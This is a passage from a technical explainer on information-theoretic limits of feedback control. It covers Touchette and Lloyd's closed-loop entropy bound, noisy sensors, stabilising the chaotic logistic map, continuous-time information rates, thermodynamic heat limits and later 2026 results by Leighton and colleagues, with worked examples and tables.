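D(q‖p) = Σ q(x') log₂ [q(x')/p(x')],

where p is the distribution of outcomes that the policy produces. It is zero when p and q are the same. The goal need not have low entropy. In poker, for instance, a player who always raises with a certain hand is easy to exploit, so the ideal is a particular mixture of raising, calling and folding.

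If the goal is to succeed every day, the distance is log₂ (1/probability of success). Without information about the weather, the agent can succeed only half the time, so its distance is 1 bit. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a distance of about 0.01 bits. Staying at home no longer counts as an achievement, and the new theorem proves that the successful agent has some information about the weather. The new comparison is also with uninformed policies facing the same weather, which removes the need to search over all initial distributions. The post gives an iterative method for calculating the best result these policies can achieve.

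The cost is a correction term. Let p₀ be the distribution of outcomes if the agent takes each action as often as before but ignores the weather. For each kind of weather, the information brings the agent closer to the goal by

D(q‖p₀) − D(q‖p) = D(p‖p₀) + Σ (q − p) log₂ (p/p₀), with the sum over x'.

Averaged over the weather, D(p‖p₀) is at most I(X;C). The correction comes from the remaining sum, which is zero if the agent meets the goal exactly. The sum can't be left out in general. For example, an agent whose only mistake is to misjudge the weather on 1% of rainy days and 1% of dry days has about 0.92 bits of information about the weather, but it comes about 0.99 bits closer to the goal.

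## Stabilising systems with noisy measurements

The closed-loop bound limits how much a controller can achieve with its information. A controller with an unreliable sensor may achieve much less than the bound allows, or even do harm by acting on that information. Touchette and Lloyd show this first for a single bit and then for systems with continuous states, including a chaotic one.

### A bit with an unreliable sensor

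Suppose that the controller that keeps or flips a bit has a sensor that errs with probability e. The controller still flips the bit whenever it reads 1. A correct reading leaves the bit at 0 and a wrong one leaves it at 1, so the final entropy is H(e), the entropy of an event with probability e, whatever the bit's initial distribution. The information gathered and the entropy removed are

I(X;C) = H(C) − H(e) and ΔH = H(X) − H(e).

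Keeping and flipping are one-to-one actions, so the open-loop maximum M is zero and ΔH cannot exceed I(X;C). For a bit that is 1 with probability 0.1:

| Error probability e | Bits gathered | Bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.53 |

At an error rate of e = 0.2, the controller gathers a tenth of a bit of information but adds a quarter of a bit of entropy. Ones are rare, so 69% of readings of 1 are wrong and most flips do harm. The controller would do better never to flip. For any error rate between 10% and 90%, no rule for choosing between the two actions beats ignoring the sensor.

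If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the entropy the controller removes equals the information it gathers, 1 − H(e) bits. A reading of 1 is then as reliable as a reading of 0, so the final bit is independent of the action and I(X';C) = 0. The 2004 paper corrects Touchette's thesis, which stated without explanation that I(X';C) was not zero here.

Repeating the procedure leaves the final entropy at H(e). At e = 0.05 the second reading supplies 0.17 bits of information, although the thesis concludes that it supplies none. A controller with a memory could use this information by flipping the bit a second time only when both readings were 1. The bit would then end at 1 in 1.2% of cases instead of 5%, and the final entropy would be 0.09 bits instead of 0.29.

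Touchette also considered an actuator that does the opposite of what it should with probability d. With a perfect sensor, the final entropy is H(d), so actuator errors raise the entropy as much as equally likely sensor errors. For a fair bit with both kinds of error, he reported without proof that the entropy falls by [1 − H(d)] I(X;C). This is only approximately true. When the sensor and actuator each err with probability 0.1, the formula gives a reduction of 0.28 bits, but the controller removes 0.32.

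### Proportional controllers

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest proportional controller, the target is zero and the controller subtracts its estimate of the position:

X' = X − C.

Every action shifts all positions by the same amount, which leaves entropy unchanged, so M is again zero.

Touchette and Lloyd's first sensor divides the line into cells of width Δ and reports the midpoint of the cell that contains X. If X is uniform over a range of 8 and the cells have width 1, the sensor supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The controller moves each cell onto the same interval, from −1/2 to 1/2. The final position is uniform over that interval and independent of the original cell, so the controller removes all 3 bits and reaches the bound.

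This requires the range to be a whole number of cells. If the range covers one and a half cells, the half cell lands on only part of the final interval, so the final position gives some information about the action. The controller then gathers 0.92 bits of information but reduces the entropy by only 0.67 bits.

The second sensor adds Gaussian noise, so C = X + Z, where X has variance P and Z has variance N. The sensor supplies ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits of information about X, which is 1 bit if P = 3 and N = 1. Subtracting the whole reading gives X' = X − (X + Z) = −Z. The variance falls from 3 to 1, so the controller removes ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 0.79 bits of entropy.

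The missing 0.21 bits are I(X';C), which is positive because the final position still depends on the reading. A large reading is usually large partly because of the noise. After a reading of 4, for example, the average position is 3, so subtracting 4 overshoots by 1 on average.

Touchette and Lloyd remove this dependence by subtracting only a fraction of the reading, γ = P/(P + N), which is 3/4 here. Then X' = X/4 − 3Z/4, with variance 3/16 + 9/16 = 3/4, a quarter of the original, so the controller removes the full 1 bit. This fraction works because γC is the average position given the reading, so the remainder after subtracting it is uncorrelated with the reading and, for Gaussian variables, independent of it.

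At full gain, the controller loses information because it responds to a noisy reading as if it were exact. If the state has variance P = 1 and the noise has variance N = 4, full gain adds 1 bit of entropy, whereas a gain of 1/5 removes 0.16 bits, equal to all the information the sensor supplies. Touchette and Lloyd attribute the inefficiency at full gain to the overlap between the distributions p(x|c) for different readings, which leads to mixing. This cannot be a sufficient explanation, because the overlap is the same at both gains.

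### Controlling a chaotic map

The logistic map is a standard example of chaos. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 to

x' = r x (1 − x),

where r is a parameter between 0 and 4. At r = 3.7825, x moves irregularly around the fixed point x* = 1 − 1/r ≈ 0.7356. A trajectory that starts exactly at x* stays there, but any small deviation grows.

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke proposed a way to stabilise such a point in 1990. The controller waits until the trajectory comes close to x*, which eventually happens by itself, and then adjusts r slightly at each step:

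r → r − γ(c − x*),

where c is the measured state and γ is the gain. In the 2004 paper's illustration the gain is −7 and the controller acts when c lies between 0.725 and 0.745. Touchette's thesis prints the gain as +7, which would roughly triple the deviation at every step.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. It is the long-run average of ln |slope of the map| along a trajectory, so small distances grow by a factor of about e^λ per step. At r = 3.7825, λ is 0.4088 and the factor is about 1.5. Touchette and Lloyd assume that a distribution spread evenly over a small interval widens by the same factor, which adds λ to its entropy. Without measurement, a controller can at best limit the increase to λ, so they set M = −λ. Entropies for the map are in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

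Once the controller has stabilised the system, the entropy stays constant and ΔH = 0. The closed-loop bound then requires I(X;C) ≥ λ. If the state is uniform over a width ε and the sensor has cells of width ε_m, the information is ln(ε/ε_m), and therefore

ε ≥ e^λ ε_m.

For a sensor with Gaussian noise of variance N and a state with variance P, the information is ½ ln(1 + P/N), which gives

P ≥ (e^(2λ) − 1) N.

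The 2000 letter had already derived the grid bound, using the smallest exponent available to the controller, but not the Gaussian one.

Touchette and Lloyd tested both bounds by simulating about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, with exponents from 0.1745 to 0.5488. They estimated the entropy from histograms of the controlled positions. With the grid sensor, the width ε was always just above the bound. With Gaussian noise, the variance P was clearly above the bound and grew in proportion to N. They attributed this excess to mixing and described it with an effective exponent λ' larger than λ.

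### Global and local stretching

A calculation not in the paper suggests another cause for much of the excess. The Lyapunov exponent averages the stretching over the whole region the uncontrolled trajectory visits, but a controlled trajectory stays near x*. The slope of the map there is 2 − r, so each step multiplies the size of a small deviation by r − 2. At r = 3.7825 this factor is 1.7825, and the local rate is ln 1.7825 ≈ 0.578 instead of 0.409. In the grid simulations plotted in Touchette's thesis, the controlled intervals are at most about 0.004 wide, so the slope varies by less than 2% across them.

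Using the local rate raises the Gaussian bound for every target:

| r | Lyapunov exponent λ | Local rate ln(r − 2) | Bound on P using λ | Bound on P using local rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5950 | 0.1745 | 0.467 | 0.42N | 1.54N |
| 3.6825 | 0.3461 | 0.520 | 1.00N | 1.83N |
| 3.7825 | 0.4088 | 0.578 | 1.27N | 2.18N |
| 3.9290 | 0.5488 | 0.657 | 2.00N | 2.72N |

Linear theory predicts what the controller should achieve. Let y be the deviation from x* at r = 3.7825. With a gain of −7, one step gives

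y' ≈ −0.42y + 1.36Z,

so the variance settles at 1.36²N/(1 − 0.42²) ≈ 2.25N. This is far above the paper's bound of 1.27N but only slightly above 2.18N. If the simulations with Gaussian noise used this gain, about nine-tenths of the predicted excess comes from using the global exponent. The rest comes from a gain that is slightly too strong: at about −6.3, linear theory reaches 2.18N exactly.

For the grid sensor, the local rate raises the bound from 1.51ε_m to 1.78ε_m. This increase may also explain part of the smaller gap in those simulations, which Touchette and Lloyd attribute to their approximations.

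The data-rate theorem, a similar result from control theory, states how much information per unit time a controller needs to stabilise an unstable system. In discrete time, the minimum is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which deviations grow in each unstable direction. A linear system whose deviations double at each step therefore needs 1 bit per step. When a nonlinear system is stabilised to an equilibrium, the eigenvalues are those of the system linearised there, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains in its literature review. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) likewise derives the minimum rate for local stabilisation from the unstable eigenvalues at the target.

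Averaging over a wider region is appropriate when the controlled system keeps visiting that region. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) averages the entropy growth over the distribution of the controlled system. When the controller stabilises the system to a point, that distribution shrinks to that point.

The open-loop maximum M must also be taken locally, over distributions near x*. The slope of the map is zero at x = 1/2, so an interval of width 0.01 centred there shrinks to less than 0.0001 in one step. If M covered all initial distributions, as Theorem 10 states, it would be unbounded for this map and the bound would be uninformative. The proof requires M to cover only the distributions p(x|c) on which the controller acts, and none of these contracts near x*.

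### Information per second

Real controllers often act continuously, but dividing the closed-loop bound by a time step Δt and letting Δt shrink does not work, because I(X;C)/Δt does not converge to a finite rate. A perfect reading of a fair bit counts as 1 bit however soon it follows the last one, so a thousand readings a second would count as 1,000 bits per second and a million readings as a million, even if the bit hardly ever changed. The definition of open-loop control also fails, because past actions have affected the system's state and so correlated it with the controller's state, even without a sensor.

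Touchette and Lloyd therefore count only new information. They condition every quantity on the controller's history up to the previous step, written C^(t−Δt), and use I(X(t);C(t)|C^(t−Δt)). If the limit exists, the bound becomes

Ḣ_closed ≤ Ḣ_open + İ,

where each Ḣ is a rate of entropy reduction and İ is the rate at which the controller gathers new information. Open-loop control now means İ = 0.

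The limit does not always exist. For example, if a perfect sensor measures a bit that flips at random times, the rate of new information grows like ln(1/Δt) as the time step shrinks. The entropy in this version is also conditional on the controller's history, so it can be low even if the controller only observes the system without stabilising it.

Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, treat the original theorem as a limit on a single action. For a controller that acts repeatedly, they add up the conditional information at each step, so a measurement contributes nothing if it repeats what earlier actions revealed.

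### Heat

For a physical system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, removing one bit of entropy corresponds to extracting k_B T ln 2 joules of heat, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Touchette and Lloyd use this to convert their bound into a limit on the heat Q that a feedback controller working in cycles can extract:

Q ≤ Q_open + (k_B T ln 2) I(X;C),

where Q_open is the open-loop maximum. This does not break the second law, because resetting the controller costs at least as much per bit. The conversion applies only to thermodynamic entropy, whereas the theorem itself holds for any system that fits the model.

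Measurement errors can make a feedback-controlled device consume work instead of producing it. Ruiz-Pino and Prados (2026), in *Entropic balance with feedback control*, studied a controller that measures a particle's position and turns the particle's potential upside down if this would lower its energy. Above a certain measurement error, the device yields no net work, even though the measurements still carry some information. Their limit on the work subtracts the information that the controller's previous setting already gave about the particle, and it predicts this threshold quite accurately.

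### The cost of staying in place

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, consider a controller that holds a noisy system in a steady state. If the controller stopped, the system's entropy would begin to change at some rate Ṡ_p. They prove that

İ ≥ Ṡ_p,

where İ is the rate at which new control actions carry information about the system's history, beyond what earlier actions carried. In a steady state the controller must remove entropy as fast as the uncontrolled dynamics add it. Ṡ_p depends only on those dynamics and the desired distribution, so it is usually much easier to calculate than İ.

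Their version of the noisy bit flips by itself at a rate γ, and the controller tries to keep it at 0 with probability ρ. The minimum information rate is

(2ρ − 1) γ ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] nats per unit time.

With γ = 1, this rate is about 0.49 bits per unit time for ρ = 0.7 and 6.5 for ρ = 0.99, and perfect control would require an infinite rate.

The controller that reaches this minimum sometimes flips the bit when it is already 0, at rate γ(1 − ρ)/ρ. For a given ρ, the controller must then flip the bit more often when the bit is 1, but each flip gives less information about the bit's value. Leighton and colleagues call this strategy probabilistic time reversal, because the controller's flips match the bit's own flips run backwards. They prove that time reversal is optimal whenever the uncontrolled changes do not depend on the state, and conjecture that it is close to optimal more generally.

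Leighton and colleagues describe Touchette and Lloyd's two papers as "conceptually related" and their own result as a significant advance, because it uses an instantaneous entropy rate instead of "path-dependent entropies". This contrast fits the conditional, continuous-time version better than Theorem 10, which uses ordinary entropies before and after one step. Leighton and colleagues' result is more closely linked to Theorem 10 than their description suggests. Their proof separates each moment into a control step and an uncontrolled step. The control step only shifts the state, so M = 0 and the entropy it removes is at most the information used, as in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. At steady state, the entropy removed equals the entropy the uncontrolled step adds. The treatment of controllers with memory and the bound on unconditional entropy in continuous time are new.

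The new bound is also more informative than the data-rate theorem, which gives only the minimum rate for stability. In one example, Leighton and colleagues consider a particle diffusing on a surface shaped like a Mexican hat, with an unstable point at the top of the central bump. The data-rate theorem requires 2 nats per unit time to stabilise the particle there. The new bound requires at least 41.6 to keep its mean squared distance from the top at 0.1. At a stable point in the valley around the bump, the data-rate theorem requires no information, but holding the particle tightly in place still requires some. Leighton and colleagues write that nobody had generalised the theorem to the noisy systems common in biology. However, control theorists had already studied information limits for noisy nonlinear systems, as the papers of 2015 and 2019 show.

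Leighton and colleagues compare their bound with the second law using a bead in a laser trap. The controller raises the trap when random motion carries the bead upwards, and so turns heat into gravitational energy without, on average, doing work on the bead. The second law requires at least 1 nat of information for each k_B T of heat. In the experimental setting they use, their bound requires at least 8.1 nats to extract 0.5 k_B T in the time the bead takes to settle in the trap, compared with 0.5 nats under the second law. The bead can extract at most about 0.54 k_B T in that time, and approaching this limit requires information at a rate that grows without limit.
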